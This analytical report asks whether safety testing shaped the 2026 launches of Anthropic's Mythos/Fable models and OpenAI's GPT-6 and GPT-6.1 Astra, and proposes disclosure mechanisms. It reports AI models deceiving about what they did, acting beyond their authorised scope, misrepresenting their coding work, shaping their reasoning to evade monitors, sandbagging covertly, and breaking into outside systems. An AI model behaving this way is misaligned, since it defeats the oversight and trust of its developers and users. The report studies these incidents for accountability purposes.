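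The June release makes it more plausible that Anthropic had a commercial motive in April. At launch, the company announced that it would make Fable 5 less useful for developing other frontier models, without telling users when it did so. It said it was worried about accelerating developers who might have weaker safeguards, but the rule also hindered competitors. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to send these requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead. However, this is not evidence that a commercial motive would have kept Mythos Preview from the public without the hacking results.

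### What the June release adds

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 went to partners who already had access to Mythos Preview.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5, June | Fable 5, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Selected partners | Vetted partners | General public |
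| Risky hacking requests | Anthropic monitors them but does not block them | Anthropic lifts some safeguards | A weaker model answers them |
| Price | Not compared here | Same as Fable 5 | Twice that of Opus 4.8 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 presumably cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic restricted only Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This is the best evidence that a shortage of computing power was not the only reason for restricting these models. Sending Fable 5's risky requests to Opus 4.8 would also have saved little computing power, because at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions did not use Opus 4.8 at all. So by June, Anthropic was restricting access because of what people could do with the model, whatever its reasons had been in April.

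Anthropic had also said in April that wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards, and wrote in the system card that future public models would block prohibited hacking requests and many other risky ones. In June, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Her explanation is more convincing because it matches the plan Anthropic described in April.

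But we can't tell from the June release when Anthropic would have released the original model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as updates of Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have spent some of the two months improving the model or adding computing power, and either could have affected the release date.

According to Stratechery, the US government's June order against Fable 5 apparently came after someone found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. A critic could argue that the safeguards were not ready and that something else determined the June release date. But even if the safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic could have sincerely believed in June that they were good enough.

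### Did Anthropic publish its risk analysis late?

Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those it had already assessed, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its risk assessment. It had 30 days to do the same if it decided that a model in internal use posed significant extra risks.

Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of seriously harmful actions by the model itself as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also said it had given the model first to staff and then to a few outside customers.

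*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke its policy, because the first partners had access weeks before the discussion came out. Anthropic should have published the discussion when they got access if that counted as public deployment, a term the policy did not define. One reader replied that the term naturally meant access for the general public, which Mythos Preview never had. Others pointed out that Anthropic had quoted the public deployment rule in its system card.

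According to the post, it is less clear whether Anthropic complied with the 30-day rule. Staff had used the model for 42 days by 7 April, but the 30 days began only when Anthropic decided that the extra risk was significant. If it decided this after 8 March, or never did, it met the deadline. The policy did not say how soon after internal release Anthropic had to decide.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied in the discussion below the post. It had changed the wording of the 30-day rule in version 3.1 of the policy on 2 April. In its August risk report, Anthropic also listed a change about the dates its reports cover and included notes on unreleased models. These changes may have been unrelated to the complaint.

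If the complaint is right, Anthropic did not follow its published policy when it gave the first partners the model, which would be another sign that the policy had little effect on this launch. Late publication would not show that Anthropic had ignored its hacking results, though, because the disputed discussion was mainly about what the model might do on its own initiative. Staff could also have finished the analysis before partners got access.

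### The most likely explanation

The hacking results very probably determined what partners could do with Mythos Preview and probably kept the model from the public in April. The timing of the tests, the cybersecurity-only terms and the different treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 all fit this explanation. Even if the results had been reassuring, Anthropic might not have released the model generally in April, because it may have lacked the computing power.

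An internal launch plan written before the first hacking tests, with a forecast of available computing power, could overturn this conclusion. If the plan already limited the model to a few customers until June because Anthropic could not serve more, the hacking results did not delay the general release, though they could still have changed the terms for partners. If the plan scheduled a general release for April and the forecast showed enough computing power for it, there would be a much stronger case that the results stopped that release.

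## Why did OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra just after finding that the model met the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and staying within instructions. The same company made both decisions within four weeks, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing different developers.

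The hacking results probably changed how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but not whether it did. The alignment results very probably stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Probably by 4 August | OpenAI starts a two-week pause in some training |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
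| 18 August | OpenAI announces the training pause |
| 1 September | OpenAI says Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, but limits its most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The break-in as a rival explanation

The July break-in gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its controls regardless of what Astra's tests found, so it is the main rival explanation for what the company did in August. Astra was not involved. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

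On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown in its work to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

The dates of the pause fit the break-in better than they fit OpenAI's conclusion about Astra. OpenAI described the two-week pause as already over, and the news outlet B360 Nepal also reported that training had resumed. A two-week pause that ended by 18 August must have started by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August. In its September account, OpenAI linked the pause only to the break-in.

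In the first week of August, before OpenAI announced anything about Astra, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The hacking tests had been running for a few days by 6 August, so worrying early scores might have contributed to the pause, but the break-in would probably have been enough to cause it on its own.

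OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Either cause could explain the hold, but the run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold is weak evidence about the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

### What the hacking result changed

Some of OpenAI's other measures are easier to assign to one cause:

| What OpenAI did | More likely cause | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Break-in | OpenAI did this immediately afterwards |
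| Tested whether models attack the infrastructure around a task | Break-in | The test uses the kind of task that led to the break-in |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Hacking result | OpenAI added this for Astra after its conclusion about the model |
| Limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a few testers | Hacking result | The break-in did not involve a malicious user |

The monitoring is the best evidence that the hacking result influenced a safeguard. OpenAI already required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The break-in alone would have given OpenAI little reason to monitor Astra more broadly than Sol, since Sol had taken part in it and Astra had not.

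The extra monitoring also required substantial resources. Automated systems check the model's actions and its written reasoning, and the most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system for monitoring customers' use of the model, based on the internal one. So a result from early August probably affected the safeguards at launch.

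It is harder to tell whether the result led OpenAI to add protections against malicious users. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into hacking, and made it refuse more requests from accounts that seemed risky. But it had strengthened its safeguards against hacking at every launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It would probably have made some of these changes even if Astra had been no better at hacking than Sol.

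### Whether the result delayed the launch

On 7 August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "their plans to delay the release". This is better evidence of a delay than OpenAI's September statement, because the official spoke before anyone knew when Astra would come out. But the official presumably knew only what OpenAI had told the government.

OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released Astra. The model was still unreleased on 7 August and came out on 3 September, so the conclusion of 6 August cannot have delayed it by more than 27 days.

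The true figure could be much lower, because the two-week pause covered some of Astra's own training. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch Astra on 20 August, and the pause alone would have pushed the launch to 3 September, then the hacking result added no delay. But if OpenAI had already finished training the version it meant to release, the pause might not have delayed the launch, and the hacking result could account for the full two weeks.

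OpenAI seems to have decided early to release Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI said it would eventually release the model. Three weeks later, the company found that Astra met the Critical threshold. It could still have changed its mind if the safeguards had failed, but it had not published a result that would force it to.

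The Preparedness Framework does not set a score that the safeguards must reach before a Critical model can launch. OpenAI did not say, for example, whether it would still have released Astra if the model had refused only 80% of attempts to trick it into giving hacking help, instead of 91.5%.

The formal finding on 1 September probably changed very little. OpenAI had already built and tested the safeguards by then, and it declared them good enough for release in the same post that announced the finding. If a hacking result influenced this launch, it was the uncertain one from early August.

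### How strictly OpenAI applied its threshold

OpenAI could have argued that Astra was below the Critical threshold. One way to meet that threshold is to break into "many" hardened systems without human help. In the expert tests that OpenAI describes in detail, Astra attacked only one browser and one operating system. Its first successful browser attack took 29 hours and worked only against a version that lacked some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took Astra another 12 hours.

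Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI relied on its own experts' results and applied the Critical label, which required stronger safeguards. It could have emphasised Irregular's findings to argue against the label, so this suggests that its reviewers were not simply choosing the most convenient interpretation. But applying the label also advertised how powerful the model was, and a lenient judgment would have been hard to defend so soon after the break-in.

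In August, OpenAI was arguably less strict about what the threshold required. Its framework calls for it to halt development until it has specified what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, but on 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. This may have complied with the framework, since OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI has treated some earlier models as over a threshold merely because it could not rule out that they were, and by that standard the framework might have required a full halt for Astra.

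### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's launch plan for GPT-6.1 Astra is better known than its plan for GPT-6 Astra. Citing the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

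OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough and showed "higher levels of deception" about what it had done. It also used outside tools and services, and took actions beyond its task, without asking permission. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions.

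Jain's account is useful because she has a senior safety role, gave her name, described specific failures and spoke as soon as the cancellation became public. A company benefits from saying it cancelled a model for safety, but it is less flattering to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the last.

OpenAI had also raised the problem before it had to justify this cancellation. In August, Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

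The known evidence that testing influenced the release decision is stronger for GPT-6.1 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reportedly planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company named the test results that worried it and did not release the model.

### Whether a published threshold covered it

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas, none of which covers deception or exceeding instructions. According to Ray, OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders do not know what the bar was.

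Alignment still matters under the framework, because a model very good at hacking could cause harm even without a malicious user. OpenAI requires monitoring and what it calls a high standard of alignment for such models. It wrote on 1 September that it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the break-in, but gave no figures.

Dangerous capability tests may therefore have contributed indirectly to the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra was probably at least as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed this. OpenAI might have tolerated the same dishonesty in a model that could not break into well-defended systems.

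OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra help explain why it held back the next version. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When told to shape this reasoning in a particular way, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1% on reasoning of moderate length. On one test where both models were asked to do badly on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's attempts and nearly all of Sol's.

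OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway. It said in the system card that it was confident because the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. That argument would not support releasing a model that respected such restrictions less than its predecessor. OpenAI published this reasoning before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not invent the reasoning afterwards to defend the cancellation.

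But GPT-6 Astra also had some worrying alignment results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, placed it in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, the model behaved maliciously towards targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 attempts.

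Another outside tester, Apollo Research, had only three days with the model. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest settings. Apollo therefore thought low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

So OpenAI does not hold back every model with bad alignment results. It might have a rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than the last one, which would fit both decisions, but it has not published one. It also released GPT-6 Astra even though the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which is a related problem.

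GPT-6.1 Astra's scores would help show how strict OpenAI's standard for release was. On one set of coding tasks, Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A model could therefore be noticeably less honest than GPT-6 Astra and still more honest than Sol. If GPT-6.1 Astra fell between the two, OpenAI's standard had risen over the summer.

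### Other reasons to shelve the model

OpenAI was under pressure. More than 1,000 technology workers had signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders had urged AI companies to pause, according to B360 Nepal. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Several senior safety staff had also left OpenAI. California's subpoena and lawsuit came after 28 September, so they could have affected the decision only if OpenAI expected them.

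Most of this pressure already existed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it cannot easily explain why the company treated the two models differently. One possible exception is Altman's call for slower AI development, which he made with other industry leaders in September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If he made it after the launch, releasing another powerful model within weeks would have been more awkward.

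Pressure could also have made the bad test result matter more. The public was worried about agents that exceeded their instructions, and GPT-6.1 Astra had that fault. OpenAI might have released it under less pressure, and might have released a better-behaved model in October 2026 despite the pressure. If both are true, the decision depended on both the pressure and the test results.

A second possibility is that OpenAI lost little by skipping this model. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and the company had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, so customers already had something new. This helps explain why OpenAI acted on the results, but it is a weak reason to cancel a release the company was still planning. OpenAI also gave up the chance to announce a major improvement to an audience of developers the next day.

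OpenAI gave up little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which matters more for predicting what it will do next time. A company that shelves an update shortly after a major launch might not shelve its only new model of the year, or one it needs to catch up with a competitor.

OpenAI may instead have skipped GPT-6.1 Astra because it expected GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, to be ready soon. It could have done this even if GPT-6.1 Astra's test results were good. The reported October plan counts against this explanation, unless OpenAI changed the plan before it saw the results. An internal schedule showing when work on GPT-6.2 Astra began would help settle the question.

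The effect of the cancellation also depends on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, reports that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case the cancellation was closer to a delay. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was at least as capable as the model planned for October, customers waited at most 60 extra days for that level of capability.

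OpenAI might also have cancelled the model because businesses do not want an agent that takes unauthorised actions and then misreports them. The test results would still have influenced the launch, since better results would have led to a release, but the motive would have been partly commercial. OpenAI has less commercial reason to cancel a model that is strong at hacking, because legitimate customers also need to find software flaws. It could therefore be reluctant to reject dangerous models even if it reliably rejects deceptive ones.

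### Why the more dangerous result led to a launch

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main result | Critical hacking ability | More deception and unauthorised action than its predecessor |
| Kind of test | Dangerous capability test | Alignment test |
| Published threshold | Yes | None for these behaviours |
| Known release plan | No date | October |
| Outcome | Release with more safeguards and limits on advanced hacking | No release |

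OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was over a formal threshold, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed an unpublished standard. It could release a model over the threshold because its thresholds trigger safeguards and do not ban a release. The company can limit who uses a model's hacking abilities, filter their requests and watch for misuse without making the model less capable.

Deception is harder to handle this way. Monitoring can catch some of it, but OpenAI regards a model's own alignment as the main protection against harmful actions that no user requested, and wrote in the system card that "there is no substitute for this". When alignment fails, the company has fewer safeguards to add and more reason to retrain or drop the model.

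The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of alignment results, at least when it has just launched something else. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so because of a dangerous capability result. To judge that, outsiders would need to see what OpenAI does when the safeguards on a model with Critical abilities fail shortly before an important launch. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient, so its leaders did not have to decide whether to give up that launch.

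## Which disclosures would let outsiders tell the difference?

Much of the uncertainty about the 2026 launches comes from a few missing facts, such as OpenAI's original launch date for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's forecast of its computing power in April, and the test scores that would have been good enough for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Developers could supply most of this evidence fairly cheaply:

| What outsiders don't know | Disclosure that would help | What it could rule out |
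| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company planned before the test | A launch plan lodged before testing | A "safety delay" to a launch that was never going to happen earlier |
| What a bad result would have changed | A sealed statement of which results would change the plan | A standard chosen after the results arrived |
| When and why the leaders decided | A dated decision memo | A decision made before the result, or reasons added afterwards |
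| Whether the safeguards reduced the danger | Test results from before and after safeguards | A new safeguard that made no difference to the ability the test found |
| Whether the rules changed | A list of every change to the safety framework | A launch that complied only because the company had quietly relaxed a rule |

### A launch plan from before the tests

Before testing starts, a developer could tell a regulator or an outside assessor its planned launch date, which customers would get access, which safeguards it already intended to use and how much computing power it expected to have. If the launch slipped after a bad result, outsiders could measure the delay. If the developer limited access despite having forecast enough chips for a general release, a chip shortage would be a much weaker explanation.

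A company could file an unrealistically early launch date to make every delay look like caution. This would be harder to keep up over several launches, because if the company missed nine dates out of ten, including those for models that passed every test, outsiders would learn to ignore its dates.

A lodged plan helps less when a model passes and comes out on time. A sealed statement is more useful then.

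### How a sealed statement works

A sealed statement is a text that a developer fixes now and reveals later. Take the earlier example of a promise to hold back a model that completes more than 20 of 50 hacking tasks until an outside team has failed to get past its misuse filters. The developer could commit to this without publishing it immediately:

1. The developer writes the statement and adds a long string of random characters.
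2. It runs the text through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters.
3. Before testing starts, it publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't later edit or backdate.
4. After the launch decision, it publishes the whole text, including the random characters.
5. Anyone can run the same function on the text and check that the fingerprints match.

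Even a tiny change to a text completely changes its SHA-256 fingerprint. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same fingerprint.

The random characters prevent guessing. Without them, a competitor that knew all the wording except the number of tasks could calculate the fingerprint for each of the 50 possible numbers and see which one matched.

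A matching fingerprint proves only that the text is unchanged. A dishonest developer could seal one strict statement and one lenient one, then reveal whichever suited the result. It could also refuse to reveal anything, or seal a statement too vague to violate. To prevent this, the rules could allow only one statement per model and set a date for revealing it. An outside assessor could also check beforehand that the statement contains a measurable trigger and a clear consequence.

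If the model crosses the threshold and the developer waits for the outside team, that is strong evidence that the tests influenced the launch. If the model completes only 12 tasks, outsiders learn that the developer had a plan but not whether the developer would have followed it.

Having a sealed plan is still some evidence that a developer would act on a bad result. Suppose 80% of developers that would act on one would voluntarily seal a specific plan, compared with 30% of the others. An outsider who thought there was a 30% chance that a developer would act would raise that to 53% after seeing such a plan. If the law required every developer to seal a plan, having one would no longer be evidence either way, and outsiders would have to wait until a model crossed the line to see whether the developer acted.

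Publishing the statement openly would be simpler and better for outsiders. Sealing it is useful when the text would reveal an unannounced model or a launch date. Sealing could also hide the cut-off from the testers, who might otherwise be tempted to stop just short of it.

### A dated decision memo

A memo can record when the leaders received each important result, which options they considered and why they chose as they did. Such a memo is much more useful if outsiders can trust its date.

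The company could publish a fingerprint of the full memo on the day of the decision and release a redacted copy later. A court or regulator that obtained the original could then check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had rewritten it. A match would show that the company had settled on those reasons by that day, but not that the memo was honest.

### Results from before and after safeguards

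*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that test results from before and after safeguards are added can each mislead without the other. Tests before safeguards estimate what someone could do with the model if they got past its protections, and tests afterwards estimate how well those protections work.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) illustrated this with older models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so as a substitute they used the chemistry questions, which were mild enough not to trigger refusals.

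The two kinds of result would also show which test could have stopped a launch. If a model has no dangerous ability even without safeguards, the developer may be able to release it regardless of the refusal test results. If it does have a dangerous ability, the launch should depend on whether the safeguards work, so outsiders should look for the score at which the developer would have judged the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI published no such score for Astra.

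A version without safeguards may not exist, because developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. Bowen and colleagues say the developer should then build one that doesn't refuse and use it for testing.

### A list of every change

The earlier comparison of framework versions found that developers leave many changes out of their own summaries. They also sometimes change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two people who downloaded the framework a month apart could read different promises.

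A list of changes is also hard to check if the old text disappears. Zhu reports that the change list for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes four versions, but the company has removed the first three from its website. Developers should keep every old version online and publish a cryptographic hash of each, as Zhu does with SHA-256 for the files in the study.

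### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. The developer must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also explain in its framework how it reviews such assessments when deciding whether to deploy. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but it must describe what it removed as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

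The law does not require a developer to disclose the planned launch date, the day its leaders decided to launch, the options they rejected or the test result that would have stopped the launch. A developer can therefore comply fully and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether the tests influenced its decision.

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators contributed. That report is fairly close to a decision memo. However, the public gets at most a summary, and the company may prepare the report after its leaders have decided. The code doesn't require the company to provide the original launch date or a plan sealed before testing.

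Zhu notes that California requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days, while the EU code requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office. Neither requires a list of the individual changes, so a developer can explain the general purpose of a revision without mentioning that it removed a particular promise.

These duties also reveal little about models that are never released. California's transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so OpenAI would not have had to publish one about GPT-6.1 Astra. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, but they don't have to publish those summaries.

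### Letters that refuse approval

The FDA used to keep most of its negative decisions on drugs confidential. When it declines to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of these letters, for products it had since approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for products it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. It redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

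Companies' own announcements had been a poor substitute for the FDA's letters declining to approve their drugs. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA reported in the *BMJ* in 2015 that companies issued no press release for 11 of 61 such letters. For another 13, the press release mentioned none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters noted higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the companies' press releases mentioned this.

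Outsiders who see only approvals cannot easily tell whether a review could have stopped a launch, so it would help if developers also published refusals. If outsiders knew that a developer's reviewers had sent back four of its last 30 models, and why, they would have much better evidence than a list of launches. They could also check whether the developer applied the same standard to the models it released.

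The comparison is limited because the FDA writes the letters and can keep a drug off the market, while most AI developers review their own models. A developer could publish refusals to launch minor models to look strict, or drop a model before the formal review so that there was nothing to publish. A disclosure rule would therefore have to cover every model that reached a certain stage of testing, even if nobody had formally proposed launching it.

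### What the new assessors can see

Outsiders don't always need to read a document themselves if someone independent can read it for them. Until recently, this was difficult. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

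OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors have described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it studies | What it can publish |
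| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people, four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
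| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring later | Its own findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only. OpenAI can ask for redactions |

None of these projects is mainly about dangerous capability tests, and their published terms don't seem to guarantee access to launch meetings or the advice that leaders receive. Transluce can read safety case documents, which may contain the argument for a launch but not the discussion of it. METR's wider access at Anthropic could extend to such discussions, but Anthropic has not said that it does.

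Assessors also have trouble learning what staff think. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

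Transluce can publish findings only about released models, so it could not publish a finding that a bad test result had led OpenAI to shelve an internal model. Such a finding would be some of the best evidence that tests matter. Transluce could still share it with the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, shows both the value and the limits of such access. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Without an outside reader, the public would not have known that Anthropic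 was less sure in private.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

A narrower task might work better for launches. An assessor could read the confidential records and publicly confirm only a few facts, such as whether the leaders had the hacking result before they decided and whether they changed the plan afterwards. These facts would reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models.

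### What disclosure would cost

Companies have a good reason to protect some of this information. Anthropic considers details about computing power and training, for example, to be commercially sensitive. A forecast of spare chips could help competitors, so companies should probably share it with an assessor and not the public. Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason to withhold an old launch date once the model is out.

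Test results can also help attackers, especially if they show exactly which tricks get past a model's safeguards. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving the detailed results to approved government bodies and telling the public at least whether the model crossed a threshold set in advance. A developer could also delay publishing a weakness until it had fixed it. The public would still have to trust the government body, which may have its own reasons to want a model released.

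Some companies will write records for show, but a false record has to agree with the lodged date, the sealed statement, the test logs and what staff later tell investigators. Each additional record makes a false account harder to maintain, if different people keep the records and the company can't edit them afterwards.

Disclosure may also make internal debate less candid. Some evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found signs that members both conformed more and prepared better, and their measure of members' influence suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm of conformity.

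An AI company's safety advisers might react more strongly, because their employer can fire them and their colleagues may own shares that lose value if a launch is delayed. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing a memo instead of a transcript, waiting a few months before releasing it, and leaving out the names of those who objected. Some people would still share their most serious doubts only by phone.
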